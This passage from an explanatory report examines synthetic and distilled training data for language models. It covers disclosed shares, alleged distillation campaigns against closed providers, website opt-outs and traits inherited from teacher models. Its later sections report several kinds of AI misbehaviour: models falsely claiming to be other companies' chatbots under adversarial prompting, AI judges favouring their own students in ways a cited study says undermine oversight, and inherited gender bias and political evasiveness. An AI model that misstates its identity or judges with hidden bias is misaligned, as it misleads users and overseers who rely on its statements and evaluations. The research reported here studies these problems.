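NVIDIA's most detailed form of grading scores every token. The student writes a text, and the teacher's score for the token $y_t$ is

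$$A_t=\log P_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid s_t)-\log P_{\text{student}}(y_t\mid s_t)$$

where $s_t$ is the prompt and everything the student has written so far. If the student gave its chosen word a probability of 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the score is +0.69 and training makes the word more likely. If the figures were 0.4 and 0.1, the score would be −1.39. This requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which NVIDIA had because it trained more than ten specialised teachers itself, at least some of them from versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra. One of them, for office work, had in turn learned from recordings of what the report calls only "a strong model".

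### Shares and token counts

Developers don't share a definition of synthetic data, so the figures they disclose are hard to compare. Some report its share of the training mix, while others report how much they generated, some of which they may never have used. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, including about 6.5 trillion of rewritten web text. They sampled Trinity Large's 17 trillion training tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If that mix contained all the synthetic text exactly once, the synthetic share would be about 40%, but their account of the data includes neither the actual share nor the name of the model that wrote the text.

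*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model* gives a more complete record of the training data for Soofi S, a German and English model. Rewritten high-quality web text made up 17.8% of the first training phase. NVIDIA's specialised science and reasoning sets added 5.9%, and its instruction-style examples about 6.8%. Both NVIDIA sources are largely model-written, which brings the total for model-written text to roughly 30%, not counting synthetic code and machine-translated German.

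| Model | Training tokens | Disclosed model-written text | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | About 10 trillion | 40% synthetic, plus 15% rewritten web | Partner's closed model |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | "Trillions" of tokens, no exact share | Developer's own earlier models |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 trillion | Rewritten text included, no share | Not named for the rewriting |
| *Nemotron 3 Nano* | 25 trillion | Rewritten high-quality web about 20%, other synthetic sets extra | Mainly open-weight Qwen3 |
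| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 20 trillion | Crawled and rewritten web together: 49% of the first phase, 38% of the second | Mainly open-weight models |
| Trinity Large | 17 trillion | Over 8 trillion generated, share of the mix not given | Not named |
| Soofi S | 26.7 trillion | Roughly 30% of the first phase, at least | Mostly open-weight, through NVIDIA's data |

Ai2 pretrained Olmo 3 on almost 6 trillion tokens of mostly crawled pages, scientific documents and code, and concentrated the synthetic text in a later stage of 100 billion tokens. Synthetic text can therefore make up a small share of a model's training data overall but a large share near the end of training.

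Model-written text also passes from one developer to another in published datasets. About 70% of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train *Motif 3* (2026), a Korean model, came from NVIDIA's releases. SK Telecom, another Korean developer, also took its model's web text mainly from NVIDIA and added new text generated by open-weight and in-house models, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). NVIDIA's releases also contain ordinary web pages, so figures like the 70% don't measure how much of the training text is model-written. But through these releases, both developers, like the German one, trained partly on Qwen's writing without having to run Qwen. Models from different companies and countries can therefore be trained on the same model's outputs.

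### Machine-written text on the web

Crawlers also collect model-written text that nobody commissioned for training. To estimate how much of it is on the web, the marketing firm Graphite ran a commercial detector on 65,000 English articles from Common Crawl (*More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, October 2025). It counted an article as machine-written if the detector attributed more than half of its text to a model. The machine-written share of new articles rose quickly after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, reached about half by November 2024 and then levelled off.

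*74% of New Webpages Include AI Content* (2025), a study by the search-marketing software company Ahrefs, found a higher figure among 900,000 pages that first appeared in April 2025. But it used a much lower threshold, counting a page if the detector found any model-written text. The detector classified only 2.5% of pages as entirely machine-written.

Detectors make errors in both directions. Graphite's detector flagged about 4% of articles from before ChatGPT, too few to account for the result, but lightly edited pages can be hard to classify. The share of AI-generated text should be lower in a training corpus than among new pages, because a crawl includes old pages and developers filter what they keep. Still, Nemotron 3 Nano's corpus included three crawl snapshots from 2025, so it almost certainly contains AI-generated text that NVIDIA didn't request.

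In the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek said it had not deliberately put synthetic text into the pretraining data of its V3 base model. It added that some crawled pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, from which V3 might have learned indirectly. A model can therefore show traces of a competitor's outputs even if its developer never used that competitor's models.

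### What providers' terms forbid

Most of the teachers that NVIDIA names are open-weight models, whose licences generally permit training on their outputs, sometimes with conditions. These conditions can still apply when another developer trains on the outputs. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an Italian model, notes that anyone who releases a model trained on one of NVIDIA's instruction datasets must also meet requirements in the Qwen and DeepSeek licences, because those models wrote the examples.

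Closed providers are stricter. OpenAI's customers own the answers they receive but may not use them to develop competing models. Its business terms make narrow exceptions, such as for classifiers kept in-house and for fine-tuning on OpenAI's own service. Anthropic forbids training competing systems without its permission, and Google has a similar rule for the Gemini API.

These are contract terms, so they bind whoever accepted them. Somebody who collects ChatGPT answers from a public forum has usually made no such promise to OpenAI. A provider can close a customer's account or sue for breach of contract, but it has no obvious contract claim against a third party who trains on a dataset the customer published. "Competing" is also open to interpretation, particularly when a university publishes a small research model.

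### Documented use of competitors' models

Chinese researchers have described in several of their own papers how they trained models on the outputs of US models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for a November 2026 story, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan reported using GPT-4o's plans to train a model that coordinates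 programming agents.

The three papers show that the practice exists and that a major developer, Alibaba, took part, but none shows that a flagship model learned from American models' outputs. Reuters gives the size of only one set, which is tiny. The review found that government documents encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to copy American models.

NVIDIA, an American company, trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on outputs from models made by the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba, and disclosed this in its report. The models' weights are public, so NVIDIA didn't need to evade any access restrictions.

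### Allegations of large-scale distillation

On 23 February 2026, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies used resellers that spread requests over many accounts. It linked the accounts to the companies mainly through network addresses and request metadata.

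Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said that MiniMax's exchanges were mostly for programming and tool use, and that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. It alleged that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric and write out reasoning for answers that were already complete. It also said that DeepSeek had asked for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

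For comparison, NVIDIA fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Nano on more than 18 million samples. If every exchange became one sample, MiniMax would have collected enough for most of a set that size, and DeepSeek enough for less than 1%. But a single agent task can take dozens of exchanges, so the number of complete examples could be much smaller.

Anthropic describes its evidence but doesn't publish the logs, so outsiders can't check the attribution. It also competes with the accused companies and argues in the same post for tighter controls on chip exports to China. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that sceptical commentators pointed to disputes over Anthropic's own collection of books and Reddit posts. Those disputes are relevant to whether the complaint is fair, but not to whether the exchanges took place. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation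 in 2023, before it was useful*, describes a larger accusation, that Alibaba's Qwen team carried out 28.8 million exchanges through nearly 25,000 accounts.

The US government made the same accusation in September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

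Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3 include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which all came out after mid-2025. R1 came out in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. These problems are a reason not to treat the lists of teacher models as established, but they don't refute the general accusation.

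The alleged 10 billion tokens would be enough to fine-tune a model for programming or reasoning, but they could not have replaced the web as the main source of text, because they would be only 0.1% of a pretraining corpus of 10 trillion tokens. Sources disagree about how much the text contributed to the student models' abilities. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several.

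China's commerce ministry responded to the accusations on 9 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run *Global Times*, reports that a spokesperson called them groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. NVIDIA's reports support that point, and Anthropic itself calls distillation legitimate in general. But calling distillation common doesn't address the specific charge that companies used false accounts to get around a ban. A US official quoted by Reuters said Chinese regulators had privately told American counterparts in July that they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but had made no concrete commitments.

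Stan, citing The Information, writes that Zhang Yiming, founder of the large Chinese developer ByteDance, barred its researchers from distilling rival models in 2023, and that several smaller Chinese rivals have since overtaken the company. Anthropic has not accused ByteDance of distillation, but neither that nor the ban proves that every team complied.

Developers seem to change teacher models as their access changes. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on OpenAI's newly released GPT-6 Astra. In late November, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that Moonshot had switched to their models because OpenAI and Anthropic were shutting it out. In December, The Information reported a wider move to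 Gemini, citing unnamed people with direct knowledge, but none of the companies has published data that would confirm it. If the reports are accurate, successive versions of one Chinese model may have learned from different American teachers, and a single version may have learned from several.

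## Whether restricted web access is the cause

If website restrictions are leading developers to use more model-written text, three patterns should appear. Developers should generate the most text of the kinds that websites have restricted, such as news. Developers who obey opt-outs or can't afford licences should rely on model-written text more than those who ignore opt-outs or can pay. Use of model-written text should also have risen after mid-2023, when large numbers of sites began to restrict AI crawlers. It did rise then, but several other explanations also fit that timing, and the other two patterns are mostly missing.

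### Which text closed and which text models write

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) removed every page in the FineWeb-Edu dataset whose site refused AI crawlers in January 2025. The 20 domains that lost the most pages were mainly news, science and technology, and health sites. The overall mix of topics barely changed, apart from somewhat less news and science and somewhat more text from personal blogs.

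Developers mostly use models to write material that news sites never supplied, such as worked mathematics solutions, code and recordings of agents using tools. They would still need to generate this material if every newspaper reopened its archive. The largest use by volume, however, is rewriting web pages. When a site blocks a crawler, the rewriting model can't use its text either, so a ban removes raw material for this kind of synthetic data.

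Programming help is a partial exception. Fan and colleagues found that the proportion of FineWeb-Edu documents that share a passage with Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, fell from 0.54% to 0.35% when they removed the restricted pages. A coding model's answers are an obvious replacement, but the original Stack Exchange posts carry an open licence, and Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) were able to take them from copies at the Internet Archive for *The Common Pile v0.1*.

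### Which developers rely on it

Microsoft, NVIDIA and Alibaba can all afford licences, yet they are among the heaviest disclosed users of model-written text. Some of the projects that are strictest about permission use much less of it. The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Kandpal and colleagues excluded all model-written text from it because it is legally unsettled whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text.

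Apertus, a pair of Swiss models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, is another test of the prediction. In *Apertus* (2025), Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues applied the opt-outs in January 2025 robots.txt files to crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of their English tokens and 4% of those in other languages. They still pretrained mainly on crawled pages and code. Model outputs became important only afterward, when Llama and Qwen models wrote candidate answers for preference tuning and a Qwen model scored some of them. Developers who don't apply opt-outs to older crawls use other models in the same way, so this step can't be attributed to the lost pages.

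The clearest example of substitution is the 211-billion-token dataset that Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) describe in *MixtureVitae*. They limited their sources to text with little legal risk and added synthetic data "to address the scarcity of organic reasoning and conversational dialogue" in those sources. They then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens from each of several datasets and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model trained on MixtureVitae scored 53%, compared with 6% for one trained on the Common Pile's filtered text.

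But models trained on web collections assembled without regard to licences scored only 2% or 3%, so unrestricted crawling wouldn't have supplied the missing skill either. In a smaller experiment, removing the instruction, reasoning and mathematics data cut the score from 47% to 3%, while removing the web text cut it only to 41%. The added data included GSM8K's own training problems, so part of the gain came from practice on the same kind of question. Nguyen and colleagues turned to synthetic data because of a shortage in permitted sources, but the same shortage exists on the open web.

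### When its use grew

Fan and colleagues also traced when the most affected domains began blocking AI crawlers. A few blocked ByteDance's crawler as early as 2021, but restrictions multiplied from mid-2023. According to a rough timeline in Tramel's *synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026), Microsoft's Phi models went from about 7 billion synthetic tokens for Phi-1 in 2023 to about 400 billion for Phi-4 in 2024. Other developers were generating trillions by 2025.

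Training on model outputs therefore grew after the blocking, but it had started earlier. Self-Instruct, which has a model write its own training tasks, dates from December 2022. Microsoft published Phi-1 in June 2023, two months before OpenAI announced GPTBot, a crawler that many sites now block. Models also became much better and cheaper at writing usable text over the same period, which would have increased the use of such text in training even if no site had restricted access.

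### What obeying opt-outs costs

Developers have more reason to replace missing text if its absence makes their models worse. Shayne Longpre leads the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits training data. In 2024 he told BetaKit that developers who respect robots.txt would produce lower-quality models (*Academics, nonprofits caught in middle of data consent fight*).

Fan and colleagues tested this by training models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. The model trained on the full dataset averaged 42.5% over ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The model trained without opted-out pages, which made up 8% of the tokens, averaged 42.8%. A model trained without those pages or the sites of 1,158 news publishers averaged 42.6%. These differences are too small to mean much. If one of the ten tests is excluded, the model trained on the full dataset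 leads the one trained without opted-out pages by about 0.3 points.

One reason for the small effect is that facts from blocked sites also appear elsewhere. Fan and colleagues found many passages from the *New York Times* on sites that had republished them. In narrower areas, the model trained only on permitted text did worse, on facts from tables and lists and on false statements designed to mislead it. In another experiment, they added opted-out medical pages near the end of training, after a model had processed 1.6 trillion permitted tokens. That model scored 63.0% on PubMedQA, a test of biomedical research questions, compared with 61.4% for a model that finished training on permitted text alone.

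The main experiment doesn't test what happens when text runs out. Both models were trained on 100 billion tokens, so other human-written pages replaced the opted-out ones in the compliant model's training data. A developer who needs more text than the open web contains would have to repeat pages, buy text or generate it. Fan and colleagues don't establish whether excluding opted-out pages reduces performance more in larger models.

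Apertus is much larger, but comparisons with other companies' models are less controlled. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report these average scores before fine-tuning, in per cent:

| Model | General language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 58.6 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 66.7 |
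| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 72.5 |

The smaller Apertus model performs about as well as its rivals, but the larger one scores well below them on factual knowledge. Opt-outs might matter more in a larger model, but the gap has other possible causes. About 40% of the pretraining text was not in English, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that they set the larger model's learning rate, the size of each training step, too low.

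Filtering the fine-tuning data by licence reduced performance more visibly. In a test on the 8-billion-parameter model, it lowered the reported average by 5.8%, and nearly all of the loss came from MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. However, this restriction concerned the licences of published datasets, not access to websites.

Kandpal and colleagues used only text with an open licence or no copyright, a stricter limit than obeying opt-outs. Their Comma model, with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, beat models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the tests. It did well on academic knowledge and code but lagged on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. Its training dataset, the Common Pile, has few of the personal blogs, hobby pages and tutorials that help with HellaSwag. Qwen3 8B did better than Comma on most tests, but it was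 trained on 36 trillion tokens.

### A price comparison

Generated text is far cheaper than licensed books. Anthropic paid roughly $3,000 per work in the *Bartz* settlement, which is about $23,000 per million tokens for a book of 130,000 tokens. That payment was for piracy, but the $5,000 licence that HarperCollins offered is even more expensive.

The table uses launch prices from August 2025 for closed models. Later models have different prices, but a model would have to be about 300 times as expensive as Claude Opus 4.1 to cost as much as the books in the settlement.

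The open-weight figure comes from SYNTH, the dataset that models generated from Wikipedia articles. Its developer, Pleias, reports in *SYNTH* (2025) that the whole project, including experiments, took 20,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips. Pleias puts the dataset at about 75 billion tokens, so a million tokens took at most 0.27 chip-hours, or about $0.80 assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour. Pleias used small models, and a large one would cost more.

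| Text | Basis | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HarperCollins book licence | $5,000 for three years | $38,000 |
| Book at the settlement rate | $3,000 | $23,000 |
| Purchased copy of a book | Assumed price of $20, before scanning | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | List price for output | $75 |
| GPT-5 | List price for output | $10 |
| Web page with a crawling fee | Assumed one cent per 1,000 tokens | $10 |
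| Small open-weight models | SYNTH's computing time | Under $1 |

The savings depend on what the developer would otherwise have used. Most web pages are still free to crawl, so generated text is not a cheaper replacement for them. Even a page that costs one cent is no more expensive than GPT-5's output. A developer who relies on the *Bartz* ruling on purchased books (summarised in Willison, 2025) can buy a copy instead of paying a licence fee. Price therefore encourages developers to substitute generated text mainly for archives available only under licence.

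A million generated tokens also contain less new information than a million tokens of books. Pleias expanded 58,698 articles into the 75 billion tokens of SYNTH, or about 1.3 million tokens per article. A million tokens of SYNTH therefore elaborates on less than one article, while a million tokens of books covers seven or eight works. A model also can't report events after its training unless someone gives it a document about them. Tramel adds that text generated from a list of topics tends to become less varied and to leave out abilities that users expect but nobody thought to specify.

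A developer may not notice these gaps. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) points out that checking whether synthetic data works requires representative real data, and a lack of such data may be why the developer turned to synthetic data. For example, a team that can't get medical articles can generate some, but it has few real ones to compare them with.

Access to a closed archive can lead to more synthetic text, because developers sometimes buy human text to generate more from it. *Eating the Rainbow*, from the data preparation company Datology AI, describes how the company rewrote legal documents belonging to the publisher Thomson Reuters. The company reports that training on the rewritten documents raised a model's score on legal tests by five percentage points.

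### What developers give as their reasons

The most detailed evidence on motives comes from Kapania and colleagues' 2024 interviews with practitioners, who named data scarcity, cost, control and competitive advantage. Their account of these motives doesn't mention crawler blocking.

Practitioners often compared model outputs with paid human work rather than with web text. One used a model to write mathematics and science examples that would otherwise have required hiring experts. Another tested models for harmful behaviour, which can take a security specialist up to 45 minutes per example. Teams also had to score thousands of outputs within weeks, too many for human reviewers. A practitioner discussing competitive advantage said that developers "all start with the same boat, which is web data". That person valued synthetic data because rivals could get the same web pages, a reason that depends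 on web data being available rather than restricted.

Two answers come closer to supporting the claim. One practitioner used generated data to avoid the "lengthier processes" of securing data rights. Another preferred synthetic customer feedback because real feedback fell under privacy law and had to be deleted after 30 days. Permission was thus one motive among several. The second case, however, concerned private records that no crawler could have collected. The interviews took place about a year after blocking accelerated, so the motive may have become more common since.

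Developers later emphasised other reasons as well. In November 2025, Pleias wrote that reasoning models need large amounts of "generally unwritten traces" of thoughts, actions and tool calls. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) proposes generating new documents from the relationships between existing ones, on the grounds that good text is running out.

However, public statements may understate legal motives. In its blog post *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI, one of the groups behind the dataset of that name, reports that researchers at some companies said lawsuits had prevented them from releasing work on training data. A company worried about lawsuits is unlikely to announce that it generates text to avoid copyright claims.

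### Rival explanations

One rival explanation is that the stock of human text is finite. BetaKit cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that there are about 300 trillion tokens of public human text, which developers could use up between 2026 and 2032. Restrictions bring that date forward, but probably not by much. If the largest training sets double in size every year, losing 8% of the stock means developers run out $\log_2(1/0.92)\approx 0.12$ years sooner, or about six weeks. If they lost 25%, they would run out about five months sooner. This calculation treats all text as equally useful, so it understates the effect if the best sources close first.

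The quality of model-written text explains its use in mathematics and code better than either kind of scarcity does. Textbooks and forums often give an answer without the intermediate steps, while a model can write out every step and a program can check the result. Quality also helps explain why developers rewrite ordinary pages. Datology AI's *BeyondWeb* reports that its rewritten text produced better models than leading public datasets did. Datology sells this service, but the MixtureVitae results also suggest that adding the right kind of text can matter more than adding more web pages.

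A shortage of computing chips is another reason to distil. Training a small model on a stronger model's solutions takes less computing power than having it discover them through reinforcement learning. In its R1 work, DeepSeek found that a mid-sized Qwen model also learned to reason better this way. The reduced need for computing power matters especially to Chinese developers, because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips. Distillation also saves time. The people quoted in Reuters' November 2026 review described it as a way to catch up with American models.

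If developers train on other models' outputs because of quality, chip shortages or the race to catch up, they would likely concentrate on reasoning, code and agent work, and use the strongest models available. The record fits this well. If restricted web access were the reason, they would likely generate synthetic news and reference text, but the disclosed datasets contain little synthetic news.

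### The case for restricted access as a cause

The best evidence for the claim comes from developers who want to publish their training data or avoid legal risk. In slides reproduced in inno3's *Open Data Flows* (2026), Pierre-Carl Langlais of Pleias argues that developers can't publicly release copyrighted pretraining data but can release well-designed synthetic data. Pleias had already acted on this reasoning by supplementing an openly licensed collection with more than 30 billion model-written words, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2024). Willison adds that if the models had trained on unlicensed text, using their output could be seen as "a form of copyright laundering". Kandpal and colleagues excluded synthetic text because of the same concern, so legal caution can also discourage substitution.

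Small developers also have fewer alternatives. Longpre told BetaKit that restrictions hit small companies, web archives, academics and nonprofits hardest. Roxana Sultan of the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, suggested combining open data with synthetic data. Legal restrictions may be broader than robots.txt surveys show. BetaKit reports that 45% to 55% of the websites in three major training datasets restrict the use of their data in their terms of service, though some of these restrictions don't mention AI.

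Restrictions could also increase rewriting indirectly. If reliable sites restrict access while weaker ones stay open, developers have more reason to improve the pages that remain. This could explain why NVIDIA started rewriting its second-best tier of web pages, but it may simply have needed more tokens. The medical results from Fan and colleagues suggest that a developer in a specialised field might lose material worth replacing.

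Restricted web access leads some open-data projects, and probably some small developers, to train on other models' outputs. It is at most a minor cause of the practice overall. For example, one NVIDIA project rewrote pages the company already had and produced about ten times as many tokens as the entire MixtureVitae dataset.

### How a study could isolate the effect

No published study appears to have measured how much model-written text developers use because sites closed. Fan and colleagues measured what a model loses when its developer obeys opt-outs, which is a different question. A study could compare developers over time if they disclosed how much of each kind of training text was model-written. It would estimate

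$$S_{dkt}=\beta\,R_{kt}\,O_d+\alpha_{dk}+\gamma_{dt}+\delta_{kt}+\varepsilon_{dkt}$$

Here $S_{dkt}$ is the model-written share of developer $d$'s text of kind $k$ in period $t$. $R_{kt}$ is the share of human text of that kind that has closed, and $O_d$ is 1 if developer $d$ obeys opt-outs and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_{dk}$ allows for lasting differences between developers, $\gamma_{dt}$ for changes in one developer's overall strategy, and $\delta_{kt}$ for changes that affect everyone, such as better mathematics models. $\varepsilon_{dkt}$ is the remaining random variation. The coefficient of interest is $\beta$, the extra substitution among developers who obey opt-outs.

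Suppose the closed share of news rises by 20 percentage points while mathematics stays open. Developers who obey opt-outs increase the model-written share of their news text by 10 points and of their mathematics text by 30 points. Developers who don't obey opt-outs increase the share by 5 points in news and 30 points in mathematics. The model-written share grew most in mathematics for both groups, but in news it grew 5 points more among developers who obeyed. Dividing 5 by 20 gives a $\beta$ of 0.25, or one extra point in the model-written share of news for every four points that closed.

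Sites may also close because AI developers want their text, which would make it hard to tell cause from effect. Platform defaults could help because they change access without a decision by each site owner, as when Shoptet added a no-training signal to Czech online shops. A researcher could check whether developers who obey such signals then began generating more Czech product text than those who don't.

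Too few developers currently publish the figures needed for such a study. Researchers could instead run an experiment in which several teams have the same budget and goal, and some are randomly assigned a collection without opted-out pages. The researchers would record how much text each team bought, repeated or generated. The teams would need to train on more tokens than the restricted collection contains, since otherwise they could replace the missing pages with other human text, as Fan and colleagues did.

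## Traits passed on in the visible content of the data

The simplest way for a student to acquire a trait is to imitate something visible in the training data. If the teacher opens many answers with "Certainly", each of those answers makes the student a little more likely to do the same. A company name, a stereotype or a piece of dangerous advice can pass in the same way. The teacher and student don't need to share a base model, because the trait is in the words. But similar behaviour in two models is weak evidence that one learned from the other, since both may have learned it from the web.

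### Claiming to be another company's model

Some chatbots claim to be a different company's product. In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to provoke such claims with adversarial prompts and had another model judge the answers. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max each falsely claimed to be another known system in 25% of attempts. Qwen-Max often named Claude, while Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 models mostly named GPT. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious answers, which fits the report that ByteDance had barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models.

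Lee and colleagues interpret these claims as signs of distillation, but some of the prompts may have suggested the answer. When they counted only false claims made in response to prompts without identity-related keywords, DeepSeek-V3's rate fell to 7%. The rates also differ sharply between base models and the assistants that developers made from them:

| Model | False claims, base model | False claims, assistant |
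|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 20.8% | 0.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 17.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.8% | 8.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that base models are more heavily distilled. A simpler explanation is that a base model has no identity of its own. When asked its name, it continues the text in a way that is common in its training data. The web, including the pages crawled for DeepSeek-V3, contains many answers from OpenAI's models. Fine-tuning then teaches the assistant its own name, and in the Qwen2.5 models this removed nearly all the false claims. A false name may therefore come from transcripts that a crawler happened to collect, and a correct name doesn't rule out distillation.

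The problem was still common in 2026. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) found that most of the models tested were inconsistent about their identity to some extent.

### Wording and formatting

The evidence for inherited style is better because it comes from controlled experiments, where researchers know what each student trained on. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two unrelated base models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A classifier trained to tell which of the two wrote an answer was right 96.5% of the time before this fine-tuning and 59.8% after it, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In the reverse experiment, they fine-tuned one base model, Qwen2.5 7B, separately on answers from Llama and from Gemma. A classifier could tell these two students apart 98.9% of the time. In these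 experiments, the teacher's text affected the students' style more than the base model did.

Much of a model's style is in its choice of words. Sun and colleagues compared five commercial chatbots and found that ChatGPT often used "certainly" and "overall", while Claude often used "according to" and "based on". A classifier identified the chatbot from its full answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It was right 88.9% of the time when the words were in random order, and 73.1% of the time when it had only the formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type.

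The chatbots also differ in the content of their answers. Accuracy was still 91.4% after another model had paraphrased all the answers. So a developer who paraphrases a teacher's answers before training would probably still pass on some of the teacher's habits.

### Judges that favour their own students

Inherited style can distort evaluations, since developers often use one model to grade another's answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each teacher's answers, and the three teachers then judged the students against one another. Let $W_{ij}$ be the percentage of comparisons that the student of teacher $i$ wins when model $j$ is the judge. The preference leakage score for two teachers is

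$$\text{PLS}(i,j)=\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W_{ii}-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{W_{jj}-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right],\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{W_{ii}+W_{ij}}{2}$$

Suppose each of the two judges awards 60% of the wins to its own student and 40% to the other's. Each student then averages 50% across the judges, and the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%.

The score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. GPT-4o and Llama may still have passed traits on to their students. If both judges rate the same style higher, they will agree about the students even if each copied its teacher closely.

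For GPT-4o and Gemini, Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher:

| Relationship | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge is the teacher | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| The judge is a close relative, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| The judge is a more distant relative, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

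Style explains part of the effect. In a later test with a newer Gemini judge, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after a model rewrote the answers to remove stylistic cues. The judges did little better than chance when Li and colleagues asked them to recognise their own students' answers, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on recognising them.

A disagreement between two judges doesn't show which is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore compared GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs of answers in which one came from a model they class as a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. GPT-4's error rate was 17.8 percentage points higher when people preferred the other model's answer than when they preferred the student's.

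Such favouritism may extend to any model similar to the judge, whether or not distillation made them similar. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges score answers from 39 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. After allowing for each model's accuracy, they found that every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

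### Social bias and political slant

Bias in generated text can affect a student model in ways that are hard to predict from the text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write professional biographies from prompts that introduced different kinds of gender bias. They then fine-tuned the same model on 3,600 examples that mixed real and generated biographies, with the generated share ranging from 0% to 50%. The model got better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's. It also recommended higher salaries for both sexes, but for nearly every kind of bias the increase was larger for men.

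When the prompt didn't specify a gender, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions, including professor and software engineer, but the gap still widened in men's favour. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o-mini, recommended salaries instead fell for men and rose for women. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's earlier fairness training may have caused the reversal. In both experiments the model trained on its own writing, so neither measures how much bias passes between unrelated models.

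Political slant can come from the developer's instructions rather than from the teacher. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders. If DeepSeek trained on them, its models learned an evasiveness that Claude showed only on request. Developers can also filter out a slant that does come from the teacher, as NVIDIA did with nationalistic reasoning traces. Students then inherit only what the filter misses.

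### Bad examples that affect unrelated answers

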